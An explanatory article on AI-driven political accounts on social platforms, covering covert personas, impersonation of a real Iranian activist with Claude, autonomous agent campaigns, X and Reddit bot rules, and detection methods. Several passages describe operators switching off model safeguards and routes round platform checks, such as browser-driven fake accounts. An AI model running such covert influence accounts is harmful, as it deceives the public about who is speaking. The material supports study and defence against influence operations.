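# AI-driven accounts in political discussion on social platforms: disclosure, community reaction and platform limits

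## What AI-driven political accounts are and how they work

An AI-driven account is a social media account for which a language model writes the posts and often also chooses and sends them. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text in response to instructions. Well-known examples are the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. AI-driven accounts take part in political argument on X (formerly Twitter), Reddit (a site of topic forums called subreddits), Bluesky (a smaller site that resembles early Twitter), Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Some disclose that they are automated, while others pose as ordinary citizens.

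The broader term "automated account", or "bot", covers any account that software runs, with or without a language model. A bot that posts the weather forecast every morning, for example, needs no AI. Estimates of how many bots are on the large platforms differ widely.

### Five kinds of account

It helps to ask who wrote a post, who decided to publish it, and who readers think is speaking.

In a covert persona account, a model writes as a person who does not exist. The operator invents a name, a face and a life story, and the profile hides the automation. University of Zurich researchers used such personas in their experiment on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Other operators impersonate a real person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation that the company had shut down, linked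 to an exiled Iranian opposition movement. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy his style, and then hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize they weren't talking to him.

A declared AI account carries a notice on its profile or in its posts that it is AI-driven. Readers can discount it, argue with it or block it, so they complain more often that it posts too much or joined a conversation where nobody wanted it, and rarely that it deceived them.

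A platform assistant is an AI account that the platform itself runs. It replies when users call it into a thread, as X users do when they tag Grok. This puts the company in an awkward position, because it also writes and enforces the rules for everyone else's accounts.

Personal agents are newer. An agent is a program in which the model chooses actions, such as which page to open or which button to press, as well as writing text. A personal agent does this for one owner, with access to the owner's accounts, and may reply to a political post in the owner's name. The owner is a real citizen with political opinions, but may never have read the reply.

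The last type is an account run by a person who asks a chatbot for an argument and pastes the result under their own name. This is a borderline case, because a human chooses every thread and posts every reply.

No single rule works well for all five. A ban on false identities covers covert personas but not declared bots. A ban on automation excludes declared bots and personal agents but not people who paste in AI-written text, who will also pass any check that a human is present. A ban on AI-written text covers those people, but also non-native speakers who wanted help with grammar. Similarly, an account label, which appears on the profile, suits an account that software runs all day, while a content label, which appears on one post, suits a single pasted comment. Platforms also prohibit coordinated inauthentic activity, in which several accounts under common control pose as independent voices,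 whether or not they use AI.

### The working loop

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. To run an account with one, an operator uses a program that fetches posts, passes them to the model and acts on the output.

In each round, the program collects a post and its replies, and adds standing instructions describing the account's persona and beliefs. The model then drafts a reply. Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, tested these two steps in isolation. They took threads from 2016 on r/The_Donald and r/HillaryClinton, which supported opposing candidates in that year's US presidential election, removed a real comment from each, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write a replacement. They gave the model the thread and a history for the supposed author, either the real user's comments from the previous year or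 an invented past as a supporter or opponent of the subreddit's candidate.

The researchers found it difficult or impossible to tell the generated comments from the real ones in random samples, though a numerical comparison of meaning separated the two sets. GPT-4 also produced agreement more readily than dissent. Over half of the comments it generated from a supporter's history backed the candidate, while fewer than 30 percent of those generated from an opponent's history criticised the candidate. These results are for an old model with its safeguards in place. Because nobody on Reddit saw the comments or could answer them, the results bear on whether a machine can write a plausible reply, not on how such a reply affects a conversation.

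After a post is drafted, the operator or the software decides which version to use, which thread to post it in, and whether to post it at all. Operators differ most in how much of this they automate. A Kenyan operator in Anthropic's report supplied the topics, talking points and hashtags and used Claude to turn them into batches of exactly 50 tweets, so a person made every political decision. The network that impersonated the Iranian activist sent content through an approval committee. In Bangladesh, one man's program requested invented news stories in fixed batches, and a second script queued the finished videos for YouTube, with little human oversight.

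After a post goes up, the program can feed replies back to the model, which answers objections, and store notes on what happened. The Iranian opposition network kept such notes in long-term memory files, along with lists of approved sources and banned words. These files let its agent keep producing content without a person directing each session.

The scripted bots of the 2010s could do very little of this. They reposted, liked, or published stored sentences when a keyword appeared, and an operation that wanted conversation had to pay people to type. Those farms of fake accounts were labour-intensive, and researchers and platforms could detect them by their repetitive patterns, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026). A language model can fit each reply to its thread, vary the wording, and keep up a character for months in most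 major languages, at a small fraction of the cost of paying a person.

Timing and shared infrastructure can still reveal coordination, even when the writing is better. Anthropic traced about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one French advertising agency, LKM Company. The sites had published near-identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, and most of the accounts that promoted them were created in the same two months.

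### Votes, ranking and moderation

What happens to a reply after it goes up depends on a few features of the platform.

Reddit users vote comments up or down, and the balance gives each comment a score. On r/changemyview they can also award a delta, a mark for a comment that changed their view. X and Bluesky have likes and reposts. These signals feed the software that decides what people see first. Reddit's usual comment order favours well-rated comments and collapses heavily downvoted ones. X's main feed orders posts by predicting what each user will respond to, so a post that provokes many replies can reach many people even if the replies are hostile.

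A vote on a post expresses an opinion and also makes the post more visible, and someone who controls many accounts can fake both effects. *Avatarobots and the crisis of democracy* (Vică, Uszkai, Dancu and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about virtual reality, but its term "synthetic majorities" fits here because AI-driven characters can make a view look far more popular than it is. Anthropic came across a commercial version sold by an Istanbul company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri. Customers bought access to a system of over 1,000 fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian politics, and its control panel let them set how many artificial views a target should receive. One request was for a million views on the sitting prime minister's account. Anthropic could not verify the engagement figures the system recorded.

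Ordinary users can reply to an AI-driven account or block it. A blocked account cannot reply to the person who blocked it, but it can continue to operate everywhere else.

On Reddit, both volunteer moderators and company staff enforce rules. The volunteers are users who run a subreddit. They write its rules, remove comments and ban accounts, but only within that subreddit, and they cannot see technical data, such as the network address behind a login, that might connect one fake account to another. Company staff can see that data and act across the whole site. On X, staff and their automated systems do nearly all the enforcement. Bluesky has staff moderators too, but also lets users run labelling services and block lists that others can subscribe to.

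Suspension, the heaviest penalty, closes an account temporarily or permanently, and the holder will notice it. A shadowban hides an account's posts from others without notifying the holder, who still sees the posts and may conclude that nobody was interested in them. An outside researcher who counts likes can make the same mistake.

### Who runs political accounts

The nine influence operations in Anthropic's report came from governments, state media, firms that sell influence, domestic party operators and the exiled Iranian movement. LKM Company's network had more than 250 commenting accounts on X and took opposite political sides for different audiences, apparently depending on who was paying. The Kenyan operator used the same routine to advertise retail brands. Anthropic linked another network, of roughly 300 accounts, to United Arab Emirates officials with high confidence.

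In most of these cases, people still ran the operation and the model supplied text, software or paperwork. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, New York Times, September 18, 2026) describes more autonomous campaigns. Citing US officials and security researchers, it reports that operators in Iran, China and Israel built agents on Chinese open models, which anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves and filled them with false political posts. The officials called it one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating the accounts to coordinating the message. According to the article, the campaigns were crude, and in most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would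 normally make a model refuse.

*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a longer reprinted version of the report, describes the Iranian campaign in more detail. Investigators judged the campaign to be state-backed. Its accounts posed as everyday Americans in major cities, spread memes and views hostile to the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed them in the first half of 2026. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, pointed out that open models run on the operator's own hardware, so no AI company can cut off the operator's access.

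Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had announced in August that it had removed what appears to be the same network. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta counted about 79,400 followers on Instagram and called the engagement "meaningful but limited". That following was unusually large for a state-backed campaign. The operators had also written to prominent politicians and news outlets to propose collaborations, but none resulted.

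Sources dispute the details of one of the Israeli campaigns. The Times's sources said that agents belonging to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm, had created thousands of accounts that commented on Israel's coming election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The company's co-founder, Maor Sellek, gave a different version in The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). He said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 existing accounts and handed them to agents, that only about 1,000 worked, that their comments had little success, and that the exercise was defensive research. The versions differ on the campaign's purpose and on whether the agents opened the accounts themselves, which was the most novel part of the story. In both, agents ran political accounts on live platforms during an election season.

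Campaigns of this type do not seem to have been the norm in 2026. Two Six Technologies, a US government contractor, tracks Russian and Chinese inauthentic accounts on X and found that they posted about half as much in 2026 as in 2024. The number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. The firm concluded that the operators were probably using AI to improve their posts rather than to produce more of them, and had not widely adopted agents to create accounts. The analysis covers only one platform and two countries. It suggests that the campaigns in the Times report may not be typical, but it does not contradict the report.

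The operations OpenAI reported that same autumn also look more traditional. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian operation. Antoniuk (2026) recounts in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russians ran a sham research centre in Latin America. Its local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for, and they wrote much of its published material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and, more often, to write progress reports for their superiors.

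The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments on politics in English and Persian, but OpenAI's investigators found that these got relatively few likes, views or replies. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that across the campaigns it examined, stories that the operators got into established media appeared to reach more people than anything they pushed through fake accounts.

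Earlier cases also drew little attention. In June 2025 OpenAI reported on Iran-linked accounts on X, some of which posed as Latinos. Their typical tweet had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. A Russian group that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 had generated comments for X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Telegram and Substack, but its audiences were fairly small. Anthropic found that most of the content in its nine cases drew little or no authentic engagement, and that the widest reach came through state radio and television.

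This evidence is limited because OpenAI and Anthropic see only the operations that used their own models, and Anthropic stopped several of its cases before they could build an audience. The companies have no record of campaigns that run on downloaded models, as the Iranian network with nearly 80,000 followers did, by the Times's account. Audience figures also don't show whether anyone changed their mind. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an unanswered question.

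## What platforms allow automated accounts to do

The large platforms all allow some automation and forbid accounts that deceive people about who is behind them. They differ in what a bot may do once it has identified itself. X has detailed rules on bot behaviour, including how many replies a bot may send. Reddit focuses on making bots recognisable and lets volunteer moderators decide where they may post. Most of Meta's and TikTok's AI rules cover images, sound and video, so a text-only account that argues about politics falls mainly under their older rules on fake identities.

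Covert operators like those described above break these rules as soon as they open an account, so the rules affect them mostly as grounds for suspension. An operator who wants to run an honest political bot has to follow the rules, and X's rules allow such a bot to do fairly little.

### X's written rules

X's *Developer Policy* requires a bot's operator to make clear what the account is and who is responsible for it, and never to mislead people about whether it is a bot. It recommends stating this in the profile. X's *Developer Guidelines* are stricter. The operator must switch on the "Automated" label, which appears under the account's name on its profile. The bio must identify the account as a bot and name whoever runs it. The operator must also link the bot to an account that a person manages, so that users have someone to contact.

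These rules are written for bots that use X's application programming interface (API), the channel X provides for outside software to read and publish posts. An account run by software that operates the website directly, with scripted clicks and typing, risks permanent suspension whatever its profile says. Many personal agents work through a browser in this way, so an owner who lets one post on X breaks the rule even if they agree with everything it posts.

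A service that runs an agent through the API still needs the owner's express consent to each type of automated action. If it lets people post to X, it must also show them exactly what it will publish beforehand. An agent that answers political posts while its owner is asleep could have the owner's consent, but it could hardly show the owner each reply before publishing it.

X does not require real names, but its *Authenticity* (2025) prohibits manufactured identities used for disruptive or deceptive behaviour, such as those with an AI-generated profile photo, a stolen biography or misleading personal details. One person or organisation may run up to ten accounts if they serve different purposes, but the accounts may not post substantially the same material or engage with the same posts and polls to make them look popular. Real people may still coordinate in support of a cause. For example,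 fifty tenants can agree to post about rent on the same morning.

The restrictions on replies matter most for political argument. X's *Automation rules* (2026), updated that April, allow an automated reply only if the recipient has asked for contact or clearly shown that they want it, for example by replying to one of the bot's posts. Following the account is not enough. The bot may send one reply per interaction and must offer an easy way to opt out. X specifically prohibits software that searches for a keyword and replies to whoever used it, which is how a simple political bot would find people to argue with.

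If a language model writes the replies, the operator also needs "prior written and explicit approval from X". Under the *Developer Guidelines*, an unapproved AI reply is a violation even when its content is helpful. The rules contain no criteria for granting approval, so an operator cannot tell whether X would accept a political bot, or whether it would treat bots on opposite sides of an issue alike. Approval does not allow the bot to pose as a human. The requirement clearly covers replies, but it is less clear whether it also covers posts on the bot's own page, because the guidelines discuss it under the heading "AI-Generated Content & Replies".

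X also bans all automated likes. A person may press a like button in an outside app, but software is not allowed to like posts by keyword, by user or on a schedule.

X's penalties range from making the account holder solve a puzzle to permanent suspension. In between, X may remove posts from search results and the main feeds, or rank replies lower. If one operator has run several accounts, X may let them choose one to keep. Under the policy, X allows appeals but does not promise to notify account holders when it restricts their reach, so such a restriction could work as a shadowban.

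### From written rules to technical blocks

On February 23, 2026, X began to enforce part of the reply rule through its API, which now rejects a reply unless the author of the original post mentioned the replying account in that post or quoted one of its posts. In the Japanese edition of its developer changelog, *変更履歴*, X wrote that the change was meant to reduce low-quality automated replies, under a heading that mentions spam generated by language models.

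Before the change, developers could cheaply run scripts that put AI-written replies under popular posts within seconds. According to the technology reporter Dwayne Cubbins, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, called the plan "Operation Kill the bots" and described the reply block as a first step to "close the front door". Automated posts that were not replies continued as before.

X narrowed the API again in April. It removed following, liking and quote posts (which republish someone else's post with a comment) from all the plans that developers can buy without negotiating a contract. It also raised the price of an ordinary post to 1.5 cents and of a post containing a link to 20 cents, but kept a summoned reply at one cent. These prices are low for a campaign. The API accepts at most 300 posts in three hours, so a bot that published ordinary posts at that limit all day would spend about $36.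 The link price may affect honest bots more, because posting a claim with a link to the evidence costs about thirteen times as much as posting the claim alone.

X's reply block applies only to software that uses the API. It does not affect a person who pastes in text from a chatbot, or an operator who breaks X's rules by controlling fake accounts through a browser or a rack of phones. The block should work well against low-effort reply spam, which relied on the API, but among political accounts it restricts declared bots more than covert ones.

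X's API block on uninvited replies does not apply to customers on Enterprise contracts, the most expensive tier, and Cubbins reports that it exempts "Public Utility" apps too. Enterprise customers still have to follow the written rules on consent and AI approval. X requires government users to buy Enterprise access, so a government's bot faces a weaker technical barrier than a hobbyist's.

Outsiders cannot easily check how well these rules work. In its *Developer Policy*, X bars API users from publishing research meant to identify rule-breaking on the platform, unless X gives written permission. Researchers seeking data under the European Union's Digital Services Act apply through a separate procedure.

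### A housing bot on X

Suppose a local campaign group with an ordinary developer account sets up a declared bot to argue that the city should allow apartment buildings near train stations. The table shows what the written rules permit the bot to do and what the API lets it do.

| Action | Written rules | API, without an Enterprise contract |
|---|---|---|
| Post an argument on its own page | Allowed | Allowed |
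| Answer a post that mentions it | One reply, if X has approved the bot | Allowed |
| Answer someone who replied to it without naming it | One reply, if X has approved the bot | Unclear |
| Enter a stranger's thread uninvited | Banned | Blocked |
| Like a post | Banned | Unavailable |
| Repost | Allowed, but not in bulk | Allowed |
| Quote a post | Allowed, but not in bulk | Unavailable |
| Follow accounts automatically | Banned | Unavailable |

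The group begins by describing the bot's purpose to X in writing. It needs X's approval to change that purpose later, for example from explaining planning law to campaigning for a council candidate. The group then switches on the "Automated" label, names itself in the bio and links the bot to an account that a staff member runs. A logo would be a safe profile picture, but presenting the bot as an invented young renter with a generated face would break X's rule against misleading profile information meant to deceive, even with the label on.

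The bot can now post arguments on its own page. X permits automated posts "for entertainment, informational, or novelty purposes", a list that does not mention persuasion. A post with figures on rents and new construction is clearly informational, but one that only asks people to vote yes is harder to classify. X also prohibits automated posts about trending topics, so if the council's vote on the plan starts to trend, the bot cannot post about it on the day when most people are discussing it, and a staff member has to write the posts instead.

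A woman who lives near one of the stations complains on X that her rent has gone up again. The bot has a relevant argument but is not allowed to offer it, even if she follows the bot, because she did not ask. If she mentions the bot and asks whether new apartments would lower her rent, it may answer once. If she objects and mentions the bot again, that appears to count as a new interaction, and it may answer again. The exchange can therefore continue as long as she keeps mentioning the bot, but the bot must stop when she tells it to.

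X permits utility bots that respond when a user mentions them in a thread. If a woman posts a complaint and her neighbour tags such a bot in a reply, the bot can apparently answer the neighbour. Its argument then appears under her post although she never invited it. Requiring a mention protects people from bots that join threads on their own, but not from bots that other users bring in.

The group could also run separate bots for two cities if each posted local material, just as X accepts separate weather accounts for New York and Los Angeles. Two accounts that made the same case, one as a tenant and the other as a homeowner, would break the rules on duplicate accounts. They would also break the rule on personas if they hid their common owner. Translation is an exception, so the group could run English and Spanish accounts with the same content.

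X also prohibits developers from inferring or storing users' political beliefs, which limits how a bot may tailor its arguments. A group running a bot may not, for example, keep a file noting that a user seems conservative and would respond better to an argument about property rights. The rule would be difficult to enforce against a language model, which can infer a person's politics from the wording of a question and adjust its answer without storing anything.

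### Reddit's [App] label

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the platform's current approach to automated accounts on March 25, 2026, in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Accounts that use automation in permitted ways receive an [App] label. Reddit removes harmful bots and may ask an account that behaves suspiciously to confirm that a person is behind it. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality here's how the platform fights back* (2026) notes that the removals, which average about 100,000 accounts a day, were a long-standing practice that Reddit had not expanded for the announcement.

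Developers register their bots with Reddit to get the label. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), Reddit began labeling apps built on its Developer Platform as "Developer Platform App" and other registered or identified bots as "App" on March 31. Reddit also notified accounts it had itself identified as bots, so an operator cannot avoid the label simply by not registering.

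Help Net Security reports that Reddit moved the label off the content that apps post and onto their account profiles, while Social Media Today describes a tag in the username. The placement affects how many people see the label in a long political thread, because few readers open every commenter's profile.

The label can appear on an account whose comments are all written by hand, although Huffman told users that when they see it, "you know you're interacting with a machine, not a person". For example, a moderator who runs a script for repetitive chores might receive the label because the account shows signs of automation, according to PPC Land. Reddit therefore encourages people to keep separate accounts for their software and for themselves.

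Reddit's voting rules are older than the label. Reddit bans "content manipulation" sitewide, which includes vote manipulation. For developers, this means a human must cast every vote. An app may pass on one person's click, but it may not decide how to vote or multiply someone's vote. A labelled political bot could therefore join an argument where the moderators allow it, but it would not be allowed to upvote its own comments.

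In August 2026, Reddit announced that third-party apps must move to its Developer Platform and that it would further restrict public access to its API (The Next Web, 2026). Reddit hosts the apps on that platform, so it will see more of what they do than it can with software hosted elsewhere.

Reddit chose not to ban AI-written text that people post. Huffman called such text "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)" and said that Reddit's current concern was whether it came from a human account. PPC Land describes this as a refusal to address AI text across the site, whereas Help Net Security reports that Reddit plans to monitor it. Both say that each subreddit may set its own standard, and many do.

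This choice means Reddit has to judge whether an account is automated, which it has some chance of doing because signs of automation in an account's behaviour are easier to check than the origin of a paragraph. But members of a political subreddit may care less about whether a person or a program posted a comment than about whether the person they are arguing with holds the opinion.

Huffman argues that voting and volunteer moderation already deal with bad comments, whether a person or an AI wrote them. "Before there was AI slop, there was slop," he wrote. Voting and moderation may work against obviously poor comments, but they offer less protection against AI-written comments that people find convincing and vote up.

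### Bluesky, Mastodon, Meta and TikTok

Bluesky's developer guidance resembles X's reply rule. A bot may reply to, like or repost a user's posts only if that user has tagged it, and Bluesky may take down a bot that does so without being tagged. Bluesky has no approval process for AI replies like X's, and relies instead on taking accounts down afterwards and on the block lists and labelling services that its users run. The housing bot would therefore be easier to launch on Bluesky, and could even like posts whose authors had tagged it.

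Mastodon is software that thousands of independently run servers use to form a shared network, so no company can set one rule for the whole network. The software has a setting that labels an account as automated on its profile. Each server's administrators decide whether to require this label and whether to allow bots or AI-written posts at all. They can also block other servers whose bots cause trouble. If one server rejects a bot, its operator can move to a more tolerant server or start a new one, but other servers may refuse to carry the bot's posts.

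Facebook expects a personal profile to belong to a real person who uses their everyday name, which rules out a bot with its own profile. Businesses and campaign groups can automate parts of a Facebook page, such as replies to messages. Meta's ban on coordinated inauthentic behaviour is its most important policy for covert political accounts, and it applies whether a person or a model writes the posts. TikTok also prohibits covert influence operations and fake engagement. Both companies can suspend a network of AI personas without proving that AI wrote the posts, which can be hard to do. These rules give little guidance to someone who wants to run a commenting account that is openly AI.

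### Labels on accounts and labels on posts

X's "Automated" label and Reddit's [App] label show that software runs an account, but not whether a language model wrote a particular post. A bot that copies official election results gets the same label as one that invents arguments about them. Content labels don't show who or what runs the account.

On X, content labels apply mainly to media. X's developer documentation for *Create Posts* describes a "made_with_ai" setting for disclosing that a post contains AI-generated media. Cubbins reported in early 2026 that X was testing a "Made with AI" label, and in February Bier promised tags that users could apply to AI-generated content themselves, according to Social Media Today. The API's definition covers a generated picture that someone adds to their own opinion, but not generated text, even a long argument posted by a bot. The housing bot would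 always need its account label, but would need a content label only when it attached a generated image.

Since 2024 Meta has required users to disclose realistic video and audio that they made or altered with AI, and TikTok similarly requires a label on realistic AI-made images, audio and video. These rules are meant to keep people from mistaking a fabricated scene for a real event. The platforms did not design them for accounts that post AI-generated text, in which every factual claim may be true.

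Most content labels also depend on the person posting to add them, and that person may have a reason not to. To enforce labelling, a platform has to detect undeclared AI content, which is harder in a short written comment than in a video.

### Political bots and the platforms' own assistants

Neither X's rules nor Reddit's labelling policy has separate requirements for political bots, so the housing bot faces the same requirements as a bot that recommends recipes. Some of X's general rules affect political bots more than others, such as those on trending topics, on inferring users' beliefs, and on deceptive media that could cause confusion about public issues. Meta requires political advertisers to disclose realistic AI-made images, video and audio. TikTok bans paid political advertising and restricts the accounts of politicians and parties. These Meta and TikTok rules don't cover an unpaid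 account that argues about politics all day, whether a person or a model writes its posts.

This neutrality spares companies from deciding which topics are political, as a special rule for political bots would require. Housing, vaccines and football stadiums can all be political. However, X's approval process for AI replies lets the company make that decision in private, without published criteria or any obligation to treat the two sides of an issue alike.

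Grok, X's own assistant, replies when users tag it, as X requires outside bots to do. But X prohibits developers from training large AI models on its content "with the exception of Grok". An outside group therefore could not train the model behind its housing bot on arguments the bot had lost on X, while X can use the same conversations to train Grok. Social Media Today noted that in February 2026, as Bier promised new measures against AI bots, X was also encouraging people to use Grok to help write their posts.

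Meta has itself created AI characters with their own Facebook and Instagram profiles and invented biographies. It labelled them as AI managed by Meta. Meta deleted the profiles after users discovered them and complained in January 2025, some because they could not block the characters.

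## How AI accounts are detected and humans verified

The labels and reply limits described above work only on accounts that their operators declare as AI-driven or that a platform identifies. To find the rest, investigators look for behaviour that shows software runs an account, text that suggests a language model wrote a post, and connections that show one operator controls many accounts. Platforms and research firms often report all of these findings under the word "inauthentic", which also covers paid commenters who type under false names, so an inauthentic account may involve no AI.

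### Behaviour

People type at a limited speed, need time to read a thread and have to sleep. Automated software often departs from these patterns. Reddit looks at signals such as how quickly an account tries to write or post, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). Reddit also plans to use reports from users, including informal comments calling another account a bot.

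Behavioural evidence works in any language, however well the account writes, and it can expose accounts that only vote or like. It is weakest where a person reviews and sends each post, because that person sets the pace of posting. It also flags harmless software, such as moderators' scripts.

Volunteer moderators and outside researchers depend on an account's public posting history. PPC Land reports that when Reddit began letting users hide their histories, moderators complained that bot farms were using the setting to conceal coordination. One moderator proposed that only accounts at least a year old should be able to hide their history, which would make bot farming more expensive. Reddit's own detection systems do not depend on the setting.

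### Text

A text classifier is a program that is trained on examples of human and machine writing and gives each new text a score. Whoever runs it picks the score above which a text counts as AI-written. Lowering that threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human writing.

Short comments give a classifier little text to analyse. OpenAI's classifier, released in January 2023, recognised 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text. The company warned that it was very unreliable on text under 1,000 characters, which includes most social media comments, and withdrew it within six months.

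Later research classifiers do better. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine open models write replies to posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. Their classifier distinguished these replies from real ones with 70 to 80 percent accuracy. This is well above chance, but a platform that banned accounts on this evidence would make many mistakes. Emotional tone was among the clearest remaining differences between the AI and human replies.

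Even a perfect text classifier could not distinguish an AI-driven account from a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer, as Reddit allows. It would also miss a covert account with human-written posts.

### Connections

Coordinated accounts leave traces that a single account does not. JAMnews' *Six-fingered ‘trolls’ working for Georgia’s authorities* (2026) describes 445 Facebook profiles that Myth Detector, a fact-checking project in the country of Georgia, identified as fake. The accounts had coordinated their likes on posts by government officials. A like contains no text for a classifier to examine.

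An account's past can also connect it to a campaign. In October 2026 Graphika, a New York firm that tracks online networks, found accounts on X posing as US voters and linked them to Spamouflage, a long-running influence campaign that analysts associate with China. According to 95.5 WSB's *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), an Associated Press report, one account appeared to replace another that had been linked to Spamouflage and removed. Four others with a history in the campaign were amplifying personas presented as supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement.

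Graphika also flagged an account with more than 200,000 followers that presented itself as a Philippine culture blog but posted pro-China material and divisive content about the United States. The firm could not determine whether someone had hijacked the account or its original operator had sold or otherwise lost it. Because accounts change hands, an old link between an account and a person or group may point to a previous owner.

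This method will usually miss a lone covert account, which has no partners to expose it. It can also implicate real people who coordinate legitimately, like the fifty tenants posting about rent, especially when the investigator has no login data to show that they live in separate homes.

### How well people recognise AI accounts

Most users have none of this data and can only read the posts. Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024), of the University of Notre Dame, ran an early test of how well people can identify bots this way. In *LLMs Among Us*, participants discussed politics with AI-driven accounts on a Mastodon server set up for the study. They knew that both people and bots were present but identified them correctly only 42 percent of the time. The choice of persona affected their judgements much more than the choice of model. The study's models, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude, are now several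 generations old.

Newer experiments also found that people do badly at telling AI writing from human writing. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025), Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues showed participants material about British politics written by models or humans. For almost all the models released since 2022, participants mistook the AI-written material for human writing more than half the time. They judged the output of several models to be human more often than they did the human writing.

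A conversation gives people more evidence than a single post, but it may not be enough to tell a person from a model. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants exchange messages with a person and a model for five minutes and then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, participants picked it as the person 73 percent of the time. The conversations were not specifically about politics.

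Participants in all three experiments were looking for a machine, whereas people scrolling through a political thread usually are not. However, a suspicious user on a real platform can open a profile and read months of posts, which participants who judged single items could not do. The experiments do not show how often people would detect a covert account they had argued with for weeks. The results suggest that user reports are a noisy signal for Reddit to rely on, particularly because users also accuse real people of being bots.

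### The base-rate problem

A detector with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 2 percent, or 20,000, are bots, and a detector catches 90 percent of the bots and wrongly flags 2 percent of the humans. It would flag 18,000 bots and 19,600 of the 980,000 humans, so fewer than half of the flagged accounts would be bots.

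This happens because humans greatly outnumber bots, so a small error rate among them produces many false positives. The same detector performs very differently as the true share of bots (the base rate) changes:

| True share of bots | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 19,900 | 18% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 19,600 | 48% |
| 20% | 180,000 | 16,000 | 92% |

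The errors also distort estimates of how common bots are. In the 2 percent example, the detector flags 3.8 percent of all accounts, nearly twice the true share. On a platform with no bots at all, it would still flag 2 percent. Anyone who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false positive rate)

For the example, that is (3.76 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), or 2 percent. A reader cannot make the correction without the error rates.

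### Four published numbers

Cyabra, a company that looks for signs of online manipulation, studied the 2026 race for governor in the US state of Georgia. It found that in some periods, including debate week, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts it classed as inauthentic, according to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026). Hundreds of accounts also showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another and responding to the same conversations.

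False positives at the rate in the example above could not produce a figure that high. If Cyabra's method caught 90 percent of inauthentic replies and wrongly flagged 2 percent of genuine ones, the true share of inauthentic replies would be about 26 percent. With a false positive rate of 10 percent, it would be about 19 percent, and with a rate of 20 percent, about 7 percent. The rate could plausibly be high during a debate, when many genuine supporters reply quickly and often to the same inflammatory posts.

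The figure also counts replies, not accounts. If 3,000 people reply once each and 100 fake accounts reply ten times each, a quarter of the replies are fake but only about 3 percent of the accounts are. "As many as" describes the worst periods, not the whole campaign. Cyabra did not establish who ran the accounts, whether they were in the United States, or why they attacked both candidates. A count of inauthentic accounts also cannot show how often a bot writes the comments, which is the question in WSB-TV's headline.

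In August 2026, X said it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted in ways that could manipulate the debate over American AI and energy policy. Their posts claimed, for example, that data centres were raising household electricity bills. X described the 200 as suspected Chinese accounts but, as TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out, did not explain the link to China, how many people they had reached or what the other accounts were doing.

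Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, searched a database of material from suspended X accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports that each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and that at least 59 accounts had no engagement. Most of the posts were links, some to local news, and others carried AI-generated cartoons. The cartoons show that AI made some of the images, but they don't show that a language model ran the accounts.

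Linvill searched for one hashtag, so he may have missed posts by some of the 200 accounts, but his search is still much better evidence of the campaign's reach than the size of the farm. X's announcement had 3.2 million views, so far more people probably read about the campaign than saw it. X's count of 200,000 bots may be correct, but a detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of 200 million genuine accounts would produce the same number. Outsiders can therefore learn little from the count unless X explains its method.

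After Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex in October 2026, posts on X claimed that Russian-run accounts had suddenly gone quiet in communities around Germany's AfD party, the MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK. Six of the most widely shared posts drew 6.3 million views in total. They most often cited a chart showing that automated traffic from Yandex's network had dropped to 0.4 percent of its recent peak.

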